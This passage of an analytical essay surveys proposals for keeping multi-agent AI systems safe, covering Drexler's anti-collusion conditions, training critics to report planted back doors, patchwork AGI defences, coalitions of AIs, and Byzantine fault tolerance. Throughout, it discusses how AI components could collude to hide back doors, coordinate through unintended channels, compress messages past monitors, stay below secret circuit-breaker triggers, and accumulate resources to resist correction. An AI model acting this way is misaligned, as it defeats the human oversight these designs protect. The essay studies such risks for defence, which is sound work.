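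The result also depends on the 5 percent figure, which represents the designers' uncertainty about what a component will do, since a component need not choose at random. Five independent components that each had an even chance of defecting would all stay silent only about 3 percent of the time, while a hundred independent components that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance would all stay silent about 90 percent of the time. Giving components better incentives to report can therefore do more to prevent collusion than adding another eighty critics.

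Yudkowsky could accept this arithmetic but reject the numbers that go into it. If silence is the better choice for each component, a sufficiently intelligent one will see that, and the chance of defection will be close to zero. Independence also becomes harder to get, because systems that reason well from the same facts tend to reach the same conclusion, even if different companies built them. The components then need different information and different interests as well as different models, so that good reasoning leads them to different choices. Drexler's conditions are meant to achieve this, but the calculation can't show that they do.

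### Training critics to report

Christiano gives a reason to expect defection whether or not the components reason their way to it. Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent. They run the network on a case, compute how slightly different versions would have scored on it, and move the network a small step towards the versions that score better.

Suppose a critic gains a point for every back door it reports, and in one case it stays silent. A version that reported would have scored higher, so training moves the critic towards reporting. The comparison holds the designer's behaviour in that case fixed, so training doesn't reward the critic's silence for favours the designer might return later. Under certain mathematical conditions, the critic's average score over many cases comes close to that of the best fixed alternative on the same cases, which would not happen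 if the critic kept giving up points for the sake of a conspiracy.

The guarantee assumes a convex problem, meaning roughly that small improvements can't get stuck short of the best solution. Training a large neural network isn't a convex problem. Christiano also grants that training might produce a system that pursues its own goals, and that such a system might collude even though training never rewarded it for doing so. He advises against combining several agents with conflicting long-term goals, because he expects them to pursue a compromise between those goals. His optimism applies to systems that developers train on immediate tasks.

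Scoring a critic is also difficult in practice, because someone has to know that the back door is there. People can plant faults for this purpose, but a critic that can tell planted faults from real ones could report only the planted ones. It is therefore important that critics lack common knowledge of the tests, since the training works best when any back door they find might be a planted one.

### The existence argument

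Drexler disputes the belief that sufficiently capable systems will collude however people arrange them. One arrangement in which collusion fails is enough to refute that belief. An arrangement in which collusion succeeds does not refute Drexler, because he never claimed that every arrangement resists it. In 2019 he quoted Christiano's complaint that the case for robust collusion made many assumptions that nobody had stated explicitly. Three years later, Drexler wrote that he had still seen no explicit argument.

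Yudkowsky qualifies his claim in *AGI Ruin* with "probably", so one counterexample would not refute it. In an exchange with Drexler, he readily accepts that in some possible set of twenty superintelligences, one would defect against the others, but he asks which sets people could produce with present training methods before someone builds a system that kills everyone. He also doubts that a defection would necessarily help humanity.

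Adam Jermyn, another participant in that exchange, thinks the existence argument sets an unhelpful standard, because people need to know how likely each approach is to work when deciding which to pursue. Drexler agrees that they should weigh such considerations, but he thinks the approaches are complementary, because arranging several systems to prevent collusion can use any progress in making individual systems trustworthy.

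Jermyn seems right about what practice requires. The existence argument is a good reason to study these designs, and it was a fair response to people who dismissed them without an argument. But the city with the new grid software needs to know whether its own critics would report the back door, and it might not get a second try. One reply to *The open agency model* says that collusion is "likewise not ruled out" and that people might have only one chance to deploy an agency with truly general intelligence.

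Drexler also considers a worst case in which almost isolated superintelligences infer that others like them exist and cooperate without communicating. He answers that systems this capable would also infer that there are systems unlike them, including hostile judges and competitors, and would conclude that deception was too risky. This argument is consistent but adds little support of its own, because the systems would reach that conclusion only if deception really were too risky, which depends on the rest of the design.

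### Objections about copies, channels and knowledge

Copies of one model are the hardest case, since each can expect the others to choose as it does. Jermyn would feel much better if developers could make a system treat its copy as a different agent, but he knows of no way to do that. Drexler replies that copies will always "collude" in the trivial sense that they give the same answer to the same input, and that they may also support each other's deceptions on different inputs. For some purposes, developers therefore have to count all copies as a single source of information. He would use systems that are not copies of the one producing the design as its critics.

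When copies do work together, he suggests keeping them from exchanging messages, so they can't coordinate on anything that requires new shared knowledge. He also suggests denying them a shared clock, so they can't time their actions together. People can restore a copy from a saved state and rerun it under different conditions as often as they like, so a deception would have to go undetected in many tests. He says many people hope to trust one AI, or a system made only of its copies, and he considers that riskier than anything he proposes.

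This reply largely concedes the objection. The design now depends on a supply of highly capable models that differ in the ways that matter, and how similar models from different developers are is an empirical question. The further restrictions on copies are useful, but two copies that already share a plan may not need messages or a clock to carry it out.

Jermyn also doubts that anyone can restrict communication between models on the internet, where he expects developers to deploy many of them because of the economic value. Drexler answers that an open channel disables only one of his six mechanisms, and only in systems whose security is flawed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, expects more capable agents to find more ways of creating their own communication systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* includes a case in which OpenAI agents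 coordinated through channels nobody had intended for them. But *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* judges that very simple measures against collusion could have stopped those agents. If so, the case is better evidence that barriers were missing than that barriers failed. It still suggests that designers should continually test whether communication is restricted, since they can't establish this once and then assume it.

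Language models also share most of their general knowledge, because developers train them on much of the same text. Drexler's condition concerns narrower information, such as who else is checking a design and what they have found. A model may have complete knowledge of chemistry and still lack this information. But a capable model could infer much about the usual arrangements, especially if it has read descriptions of them. Withholding is most reliable for details that change from case to case, such as which faults people have planted.

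Yudkowsky has a different worry about checks between AIs. A system that looks for deception has to be good at thinking about deception, other minds and conflict, the abilities he would least like a dangerous AI to have. He would rather build one AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds at all. He doesn't expect this to succeed, but he guesses it would be safer than a group of AIs spying on one another.

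Drexler's plans make this worry more pressing. He wants AI systems to search for military strategies that would cause destruction or gain power, while competing systems look for ways to defeat them, so that people can prepare strong defences before anyone attacks. His closest answer to Yudkowsky is to run these contests in "boxed simulators", where the strategies have no effect on the outside world. A box limits what the attacking systems can do, but they keep the skills they have learned. It would also fail to protect people if the attackers and defenders agreed to conceal the best attack. The value of a narrow AI with an alarm depends on people being able to detect what it is thinking about, which is also a large assumption.

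### Large ensembles and two-player contests

An intermediate view appears in discussions of the Open Agency Architecture, a more detailed plan that takes its name and many of its main ideas from Drexler. On this view, designers can make collusion very unlikely, but only with careful design and a large ensemble of systems. In an unconstrained game between two players, the chance of collusion probably approaches certainty as the players become more capable.

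AI safety via debate is a proposal in which AIs argue before a human judge. Drexler's conditions help explain why it might be vulnerable to collusion, because there are only two players, they may be copies of one model, and each can read what the other says. But the game is zero-sum, so the players could gain by colluding only if they cared about something outside it, such as control of the universe. The debate's safety therefore depends on whether training gives them only the goal of winning, and Christiano is fairly hopeful about this while Yudkowsky is not.

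Another proposal from the same discussion is to limit what AIs could achieve by colluding. Some search algorithms run much faster with good hints, but any answer they give is correct even if the hints are bad. For the grid software, such an algorithm could search for an input that opens a back door, or prove that none exists, while AIs suggest where to look first. Bad suggestions might make the search hopelessly slow, but they couldn't make it certify unsafe software. The city would first have to state precisely what the software must never do, which is hard but perhaps possible for a power grid.

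## The view that the collective itself is the intelligence to be made safe

In Drexler's agencies, a designer decides which systems propose and which check. But agents from different companies may interact online and start working together without anyone having planned the group. On a third view, such a group could have general or even superhuman abilities that none of its members has. Testing each member separately would then miss the most capable system, which is the group itself. Safety work would have to cover the group too, whether or not it counts as one agent.

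### A population of general agents

In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo (2020) argues that humans were able to take over the world because millions of them passed on what they learned, since no single human was intelligent enough to do it alone. He expects something similar with AI even if developers train only one general system, because they will copy it many times to get more work done and let the copies share their knowledge. He calls the result a collective AGI (artificial general intelligence).

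The members of a collective AGI are more like a human workforce than like the modules of a single system or the services in Drexler's market. They may start out identical, but each is generally intelligent, can switch roles and may have large goals of its own, and they cooperate because it suits each of them. Developers train the modules of a single system together on one objective, while Drexler's services each learn a different task.

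Ngo compares such a collective with a single AGI that can do the same amount of intellectual work. The collective might be easier to understand, since its members need a common language to communicate and people could limit how much the members send. One reader objected that agents under such a limit would compress their messages, and a well-compressed message looks like noise to anyone who can't decompress it.

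The collective would also be more flexible. Ngo thinks a human with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans working together, but improving how two people work together is far easier than enlarging a brain. A collective AGI could likewise reorganise itself, so any safety test of the group might be out of date soon after people ran it.

A collective is probably harder to retrain than a single system, which people can train on a new objective the way they trained it on the old one. With a group, they also have to work out which member to credit for a result. An agent that starts learning a new skill may get in the others' way at first, and if the group's score falls, training discourages that agent from continuing to learn the skill.

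Ngo is least sure about agency. A collective may pursue goals less single-mindedly than one system would, because its members have different aims. But competition between members could make the whole group behave more dangerously, as competition between companies has made humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. He finds it unclear whether people should prefer a collective or a single system trained by the same method.

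### The patchwork hypothesis

Ngo assumes that each member of the collective is already generally intelligent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, and argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. In their example, agents work together to produce a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and a coordinator assigns the work and writes the summary.

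One reason to expect a patchwork is that individual systems have uneven skills. Tomašev and colleagues note that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. This reason has weakened. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, put the length of task that Claude Mythos Preview can complete half the time at 16 hours or more of skilled human work. If single systems keep improving this fast, one of them may become general before any group does.

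The economic reason has held up better. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough, and developers build specialised agents to meet that demand. This makes it likely that there will be a great many agents, but it doesn't make it likely that general intelligence will appear in the group first. Standard protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, help agents connect to tools and one another. Members of an AI group can also exchange information much faster than people in an organisation can, and a coordinator can deal with every member directly, without layers of management.

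How soon a patchwork AGI forms depends partly on the cost of putting agents to work. The network remains sparse if that cost stays high, but if common standards bring it close to zero, the network could grow more complex faster than people build safeguards. A better coordinating program could also suddenly turn an ordinary network into a patchwork AGI, though one might form without any central coordinator. People might be part of the patchwork, doing narrow jobs for agents that set the objectives.

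A patchwork AGI would have no launch date, so people might not notice it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents routinely solve but no member can solve alone. When those tasks cover enough areas of thought, the group counts as an AGI. Overseers could also watch for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information, because such clusters might be turning into an "intelligence core".

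### Four layers of defence

The defences start from the idea of an economy for agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies these by whether people design them or they arise spontaneously, and by how easily activity inside them affects the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues want a designed economy with a guarded boundary. They propose four layers of protection because they don't expect any single measure to be enough.

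The first layer is the design of the market. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check code, payments and messages before they took effect outside the market. Without these controls, a group of agents that suddenly became very capable could act directly on the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues concede that the market is useful only because it affects the outside world, so every useful channel is also a possible leak. A capable system might also overwhelm or manipulate the human reviewers.

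Inside the market, prices would help make agents behave safely. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless certified agents were able to charge more. Agents would also pay for harm they cause to others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee to fill a shared database with text that is 95 percent redundant, because this makes everybody's searches slower and less accurate. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, a tamper-proof record of its actions, and a deposit it would lose if it misbehaved. Circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, would slow or stop the market if transactions multiplied too fast. Barriers between parts of the market and caps on computing power would make it harder for a group of agents to use its abilities to gain more.

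The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, since market rules can't do much with unreliable participants. An agent must stop when an authorised overseer orders it to. The overseer must also be able to find any work the agent has delegated, because stopping one agent achieves little if twenty others carry on with its task. Each agent must also resist malicious instructions, since it will deal mostly with strangers' agents rather than a user it can trust.

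The third layer is monitoring, meant to catch behaviour nobody anticipated. If agents knew what triggered a circuit breaker, they could stay just below the limit, so overseers would keep the triggers secret and change them. Testers would attack whole groups as well as single agents.

The fourth layer is law, which adds an authority outside the market's own code. Courts could hold a group of agents liable, as they do a company, without first identifying which member was at fault. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents. Regulators would act against any group that accumulated too much money or computing power, which it could use to resist correction. Countries would harmonise their rules so that none became a refuge for dangerous agents.

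### How much the layers would protect

As Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, these layers protect people only if they tend to fail for different reasons. That is hard to arrange if the agents, the AI judges that decide whether an agent has fulfilled its contract, and the automated monitors all run on the same few models. *Distributional AGI Safety* mentions shared models as an advantage of AI groups, since copies are less likely to work at cross purposes, but sharing models also means the same flaw could make several defences fail together. Although the plan has independent bodies supply the judges, those bodies can still use the same model.

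A bigger difficulty is that Tomašev and colleagues worry most about a patchwork that forms spontaneously in an open network, while their defences apply to a designed market. *Virtual Agent Economies* treats the open, unplanned economy as the default. If agents can do business more cheaply in the open economy, many of their owners will keep them out of the guarded market. The legal layer would have to bring those agents into the guarded market, so the other three layers are less independent of it than they appear.

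Tomašev and colleagues also argue that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate interactions between agents but can't easily regulate thoughts inside one mind. I think this is their best argument, and it resembles Drexler's point that an agency has to pass its plans from one component to another. But people could read very few of the messages in a project as large as the Navier–Stokes one, so other AI systems would have to read most of them.

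We have reason to examine groups even if the patchwork hypothesis is false. Pierucci and Galisai (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that individually well-aligned agents can drift into collusion as they interact, in ways that an audit of any single agent can't detect. They propose governing the group through explicit norms, monitoring, rewards and sanctions.

### Reasoning as social organisation

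Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and claim that intelligence has always been collective. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand the economy those accounts helped run, so in their view the system was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next great advance to come from societies of people and agents, and think the usual picture of a single enormous mind is almost certainly wrong.

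Part of their evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out steps before answering. In an earlier study of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, they and their co-workers found that the steps often read like an argument between several people who question and correct one another. By strengthening this conversational style, they showed that it partly explains why these models do better on hard problems. Models also became more conversational when training rewarded them only for correct answers.

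These findings suggest that internal argument helps a model reason. They don't show that future AI will consist of many separate agents. They may even be evidence against that, because if one model can hold the whole debate by itself, a developer can get some of the benefits of a society from a single system. The voices in that debate also share the same weights, so a principal shouldn't count them as independent checks.

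Evans and colleagues recommend relying on institutions for safety more than on the good character of each agent. A court works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Similarly, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring system for discrimination, and a court's AI could check whether the government's own risk assessments were constitutional. But a court also needs a judge who has no secret arrangement with the prosecutor, which clear roles don't ensure.

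### Whether many AIs would stay many

All these proposals assume that power stays divided among many agents. If one AI took control of everything, people would have had to get its goals right the first time. If many AIs of similar strength remained, people could learn from early mistakes. The other AIs could also contain a dangerous one, much as societies survive having criminals. This works only if defending is not much harder than attacking.

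Whether the leading AI can pull away from its rivals depends on the size of its lead and how fast they are all improving. Suppose two AIs double in capability every 24 weeks and one is 12 weeks ahead. The leader will always be about 1.4 times as capable as the other. If they double every two weeks, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. Training a large model now takes months, so a short lead probably won't be decisive. But an AI may be able to improve some of its own software much faster, or use a cyberattack to sabotage a rival's training before the rival catches up.

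Weaker AIs could also combine. If capabilities simply add up, a leader that is 1.4 times as capable as each rival can beat any one of them but loses narrowly to two, while a leader that is 64 times as capable loses only to a coalition of more than 64. Players of empire-building strategy games tend to unite against whoever is winning, which often leads to a long stalemate between blocs. AIs that understood the threat would have the same reason to unite, so a world of many AIs might last without anyone in charge.

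This works only if the weaker AIs notice the threat in time and trust each other enough to act. But AIs that are good at forming coalitions might also be good at ending the stalemate by agreement. They could divide the universe in proportion to their strength, or merge in the way Dai describes, and neither deal includes a share for people.

Even a lasting balance among AIs could go badly for people, because competition may lead to a world that hardly anybody would have chosen. Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future" in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* and gives the rise of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, though humanity never decided to make that change.

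Assadi names three things that could each stop such competition: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, and a defensive advantage so strong that communities can ignore their competitors. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability is at least the probability that all three will be missing. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 percent chance of no world government, a 60 percent chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 70 percent chance of no defensive advantage if both of the others are missing. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least 21 percent. Dismissing such a future would require high confidence that at least one of the three will exist.

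### The argument over a top-level enforcer

Plex, a pseudonymous AI safety researcher, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argued about whether such protection has to come from the top. The transcript, first posted as SayIt's *Conversation with plex* (2025), dates the exchange to 20 October 2025.

Plex expects AIs that devote few resources to people to outgrow AIs that devote more. The conversation's main example is the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels where vast AIs called Minds run spaceships and look after the humans aboard. If the Minds competed for power under a rule that every ship must carry 100,000 conscious humans, Plex thinks each Mind would meet the rule with as few resources as possible. In Plex's reading, humans in the novels are protected because the Minds share values and would unite against any Mind that did something repulsive. Plex therefore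 calls the Culture "a kind of singleton", although no Mind rules the others.

Tang agrees that a defector nobody can punish would win, but wants to build the protection from the bottom up. Communities would first practise on existing systems, such as algorithms that recommend posts and videos, and then create "Kamis", local AI stewards that each care about only one community. Conflicts between communities would be settled one level up, but never at the very top. Tang hopes this could resemble symbiogenesis, in which a larger organism absorbs a smaller one and the two form a stable whole, as happened with the mitochondria in our cells. Plex replies that people in such a whole would be an unnecessary appendage, and that AIs that dropped them would win.

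Much of this disagreement is about whether the Kamis would stay limited. Tang thinks they could if everyone came to see unlimited systems as irresponsible, as happened with Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out such chemicals, set its deadlines before the alternatives were viable on a large scale. Plex answers that companies will earn more from less limited systems, and that nobody has held back a technology of comparable economic and strategic importance. Plex also thinks it is much easier to hide how unlimited a system is than to find out. This seems to me the strongest objection to the comparison, since scientists can't yet measure an AI's ambitions the way they can measure Freon in the air.

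Tang's proposal would still need somebody to stop defectors, and Tang would rely on enough of the large players to do it. Whether such an enforcer is a singleton depends on how much it has to do. To keep power divided, it only has to prevent any AI from conquering the others. A pact with that single rule might do this without steering the world towards any goal, and then it would not meet Bostrom's definition. To keep competition from squeezing people out, the enforcer would also have to limit how AIs spend and multiply, perhaps by taxing them or reserving land and energy for people. Bostrom counts these among the powers of a singleton.

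An enforcer that could protect people from competition everywhere would therefore probably be a singleton, though it might be as loose as a world republic and rarely interfere. Assadi's defensive advantage is the main alternative to such an enforcer, but it would help people only if they still controlled their own communities when they gained it.

The guarded market raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because it needs some central infrastructure for identities, records and emergency stops. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture this infrastructure and switch off the safeguards or turn them into weapons. They ask for ways to keep the enforcers accountable but don't offer a specific one. Evans and colleagues would divide the power among institutions that check one another. That could work even inside a singleton, as it does inside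 a republic, but only if the institutions don't collude. If the institutions are run by AIs that can unite against a rogue AI, those AIs can also unite against people.

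## Whether a superintelligence must be distributed to be reliable

The way multiple AIs behave together would matter much less if a superintelligence could be one machine in one place. A simple argument against this is that machines break down, a fire or an attack can destroy a whole site, and signals take time to travel, so a system that must survive will run on many machines in many places.

The claim that a superintelligence must run on many machines to be reliable is mostly right. The case that it will therefore contain several decision-makers is much weaker, because engineers have known for decades how to make many computers behave as one.

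### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Early computers ran on vacuum tubes, which often failed. Von Neumann (1952), in lectures published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, studied how a machine could be more reliable than its parts. Without correction, small errors accumulate. Suppose a memory unit must renew its stored value every cycle and gets it wrong one time in a hundred. By his formula, after a hundred cycles the value is right only about 57 percent of the time, little better than chance. Gács (1986) concludes more generally that stored information decays unless something actively maintains it, and that reliable computation with unreliable components "must use massive parallelism".

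The simplest way to correct errors is to have three machines do the same work and take the majority answer. Suppose each machine is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if all three machines are wrong, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). These add up to 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is 0.01, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 answers, compared with once in 100 for a single machine. Voting helps only when each machine is right more often than not. If *p* is 0.6, the majority is wrong about 65 percent of the time.

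But whatever counts the votes can also fail. If the vote counter also errs one time in a hundred, the final answer is wrong slightly more than one time in a hundred, so the two extra machines haven't made the system more reliable. Von Neumann avoided relying on a single counter by sending every signal along a bundle of lines. He treated the bundle as a "yes" if at least 93 percent of its lines carried the signal and as a "no" if at most 7 percent did. Many small vote counters along the way pushed the share of lines carrying the signal back towards all or none.

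He calculated that if the parts fail one time in 200, a bundle of 1,000 lines would malfunction about 3 times in 100, and a bundle of 10,000 lines only a few times in ten billion. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors, which he considered impractical with the technology of his day. If the parts fail more than about 1.07 percent of the time, no bundle is large enough to make this design reliable.

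These results require many parts, but the parts could all sit in one cabinet. The results also matter less as parts improve, and modern chips are far more reliable than vacuum tubes. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) write that they know of only two ways to make a computer system reliable. One is to use reliable components, and the other is to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. The vote can be between chips on one board, or between whole sites in a missile defence system that has to survive a nuclear attack on some of its sites.

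How far a superintelligence would have to spread out therefore depends on what it has to survive. Surviving a fire takes only two buildings, but surviving a war might take several continents, and surviving the loss of the Earth would take another planet.

### Mistakes that separate programs share

Voting works as well as the formula predicts only if the machines fail independently. Failures from hardware wear are close to independent, as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes, but failures from faults in a program's design may not be. Three machines running the same faulty program will give the same wrong answer, so voting will not catch the error.

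In 1978, engineers proposed a remedy called N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a vote decides between the outputs. They hoped that different people would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

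They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight of the programs failed at once.

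Many of the joint failures involved programs from both universities, so habits that students at one university might have picked up from the same teachers would not explain all of them. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably not have failed together even once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, testing whether three points lay on a straight line, checked for an angle of 0 or 180 degrees but not both. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave similar answers. Knight and Leveson suggest that people working separately make mistakes in the same places because some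 parts of a problem are harder than others.

Voting would still have helped. Their published failure counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million. The average single program failed on about 700, so voting would have reduced failures nineteenfold. But if failures had been independent, the figure would have been about 1 in a million, so anyone who relied on the formula would have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

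Even a small share of joint failures can make voting much less reliable. Suppose each machine is wrong one time in a hundred, as before, but a tenth of its errors have a cause that affects all three machines at once. The majority is then wrong about 0.12 percent of the time, four times as often as with independent errors, and adding machines cannot bring this below 0.1 percent.

Knight and Leveson tested one problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines, and they do not conclude that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complain in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of inaccurate statements about what they had done. The larger difficulty is that designers can't easily show that their own system is an exception to the result. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental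 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

The question is current again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and people have started experimenting with this, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson's programs were written by 27 different people. If one model writes all the versions, they will presumably share more mistakes than those programs did.

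### Many machines that behave as one

Voting also requires the working machines to agree with each other. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) describes state machine replication, the standard way to keep a replicated system in agreement. If every machine is deterministic, starts in the same state and handles the same requests in the same order, all those that work properly will produce the same output.

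Machines that receive the same requests can still end up with different records if they process them in different orders. Suppose a bank account holds $100, and one request deposits $100 while another adds 10 percent interest. A machine that adds the interest first ends up with $210, and a machine that adds the deposit first ends up with $220. Neither has broken down, but their records no longer match, so a vote between them would be meaningless.

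A faulty machine can cause such differences by sending different messages to different machines. Lamport and colleagues illustrate this with generals of the Byzantine army camped around a city. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and some generals may be traitors. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's plan.

If one of three generals may be a traitor, they can't guarantee both that loyal lieutenants act alike and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose the commander orders one lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports an order to retreat. The other lieutenant may be lying, in which case the first must obey the loyal commander and attack. Or the commander may be a traitor who gave them different orders. The first lieutenant can't tell which is true, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same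 reasoning, a loyal lieutenant who was told to retreat has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the others what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he knows about. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same list of orders, so they reach the same decision. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each of the other two still has two true orders and one false one.

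Tolerating *f* traitors requires at least 3*f* + 1 generals unless the generals can sign their orders in a way that nobody can forge. With such signatures, the problem has a solution for any number of traitors, because two different orders signed by the same commander prove that the commander is a traitor.

The number of machines a system needs therefore depends on how its machines might fail and on what they have to agree about.

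| How a machine may fail | Do the machines already have the same requests in the same order? | Machines needed if *f* may fail | Needed if one may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stops, and the others can tell | Yes | *f* + 1 | 2 |
| It does anything at all | Yes | 2*f* + 1 | 3 |
| It does anything at all | No, and messages carry no signatures | 3*f* + 1 | 4 |

Agreement takes many messages. With ten generals and three traitors, the method for unsigned messages can require 3,024 messages for a single order. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, found a much faster method that works on networks like the internet, where messages may arrive late or not at all. They used it to run copies of a file storage service on several machines, and in their tests the service was only 3 percent slower than a standard one with a single copy.

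Their method needs 3*f* + 1 machines even though it uses signatures. The system can't wait for every machine to answer, since *f* of them may be broken and silent. But the silent machines may only be slow, in which case *f* of the machines that did answer may be faulty. Answers from working machines must still outnumber those from faulty ones. The user's own computer counts the votes and accepts a result once *f* + 1 machines have returned it, since at least one of them must be working properly. This removes the central vote counter that worried von Neumann.

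Castro and Liskov's service runs on many machines, but to its users it "behaves like a centralized implementation" that carries out one operation at a time. Designers could build a superintelligence the same way, with copies of one model in a dozen cities. If the model picks its words partly at random, every copy would have to use the same random numbers. Such a system would survive the destruction of several sites. But it would make only one decision at a time, and relying on its copies to check each other's intentions would be no safer than relying on a single machine.

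### Delay and local discretion

Distance is a better reason for a system to have parts that decide for themselves. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres away. Castro and Liskov's method needs two round trips between machines for each change to the shared records, which would take about 0.4 seconds over that distance. That delay is short enough for running a company or planning a war, but too long for braking a car.

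A signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits, so the same two round trips would take between about 12 and 88 minutes.

The CAP theorem (short for consistency, availability and partition tolerance) applies to services that keep copies of their data in several places. When the network splits into groups that can't communicate, such a service can't both answer every request and keep all its answers consistent.

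Suppose a superintelligence has one site on Earth and one on Mars, and they share a budget of 100 units of fuel. While the link between them is down, each site receives a request for 70 units. If both approve, they have promised 140 units, which is more than the budget allows. If either waits for the link to return, it leaves a request unanswered, perhaps one for an emergency. Better engineering can't remove this choice, since neither site can know what the other has promised. A slow link creates much the same problem whenever a decision can't wait for a reply.

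Castro and Liskov chose consistency. In their design, long delays can stop the service from answering but can't make its records contradict each other. A superintelligence built this way with three copies on Earth and one on Mars could carry on after losing contact with Mars, because agreement needs only three of the four machines. The copy on Mars would have to wait until contact returned, so it would be useful as a backup for the system on Earth but not for running anything on Mars.

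If the site on Mars has to act while it is cut off, it needs local discretion, meaning authority to decide some things without asking. Designers can limit this discretion in advance, for example by giving each site 50 units of fuel to use as it chooses. But the sites will still do different things, and each will learn things the other doesn't know.

How far the sites diverge depends on what changes at each one. If both run the same fixed model and only their records differ, they can exchange records when the link returns and continue from the same state, although they can't undo what they have already done. If each site also retrains its model on what it has seen, the models will differ too, and models are much harder to combine than records. The sites might then have different goals, and whether they would still be one agent is a separate question.

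On Earth, communication delay alone is a weak reason to divide the planning. Small controllers can handle whatever needs a response within milliseconds, as a circuit breaker does in a power grid, and they don't need long-term goals to do it.

### Whether a superintelligence would split itself

The forum post *AI will multiply* argues that an AI would choose to become many agents even if nobody designed it that way. It describes an advanced AI as "a highly coordinated population of agents" and calls making copies a convergent instrumental subgoal, meaning a step that helps with almost any final goal. Several small agents may handle a set of varied tasks more efficiently than one large agent. A population is also harder to wipe out and can try several strategies at once. Copies could pose as independent parties to gain influence, and could act quickly in distant places, especially in space.

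One reader objected that most of these advantages don't require more than one agent. If an AI runs on millions of computers and half of them switch off, it only slows down, so it already has the safety the post expects from a population. A single AI could also open a million fake social media accounts.

The same reader doubted that splitting saves resources, because solving ten copies of a problem together can take less than ten times the work of solving one. Some problems also need one capable mind. A human proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which a barn full of chickens could not do even if their combined brain mass were larger. A system that divides up its observations can also miss patterns that a unified one would notice. For example, a detective who interviews every worker in a hotel may solve a crime even though no worker saw anything odd.

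The objection is convincing about survival but less so about cost. State machine replication gives a system most of the protection that the post attributes to a population. Companies already use cheap specialised agents alongside expensive general ones, though, and nobody knows whether this will still make sense for far more capable systems.

Both sides accept that distance matters. The reader imagined one computer on Earth and one on Mars that make small decisions separately but form their long-term plans together, exchanging raw thoughts instead of sentences. The reader said this would "kind of" be two agents.

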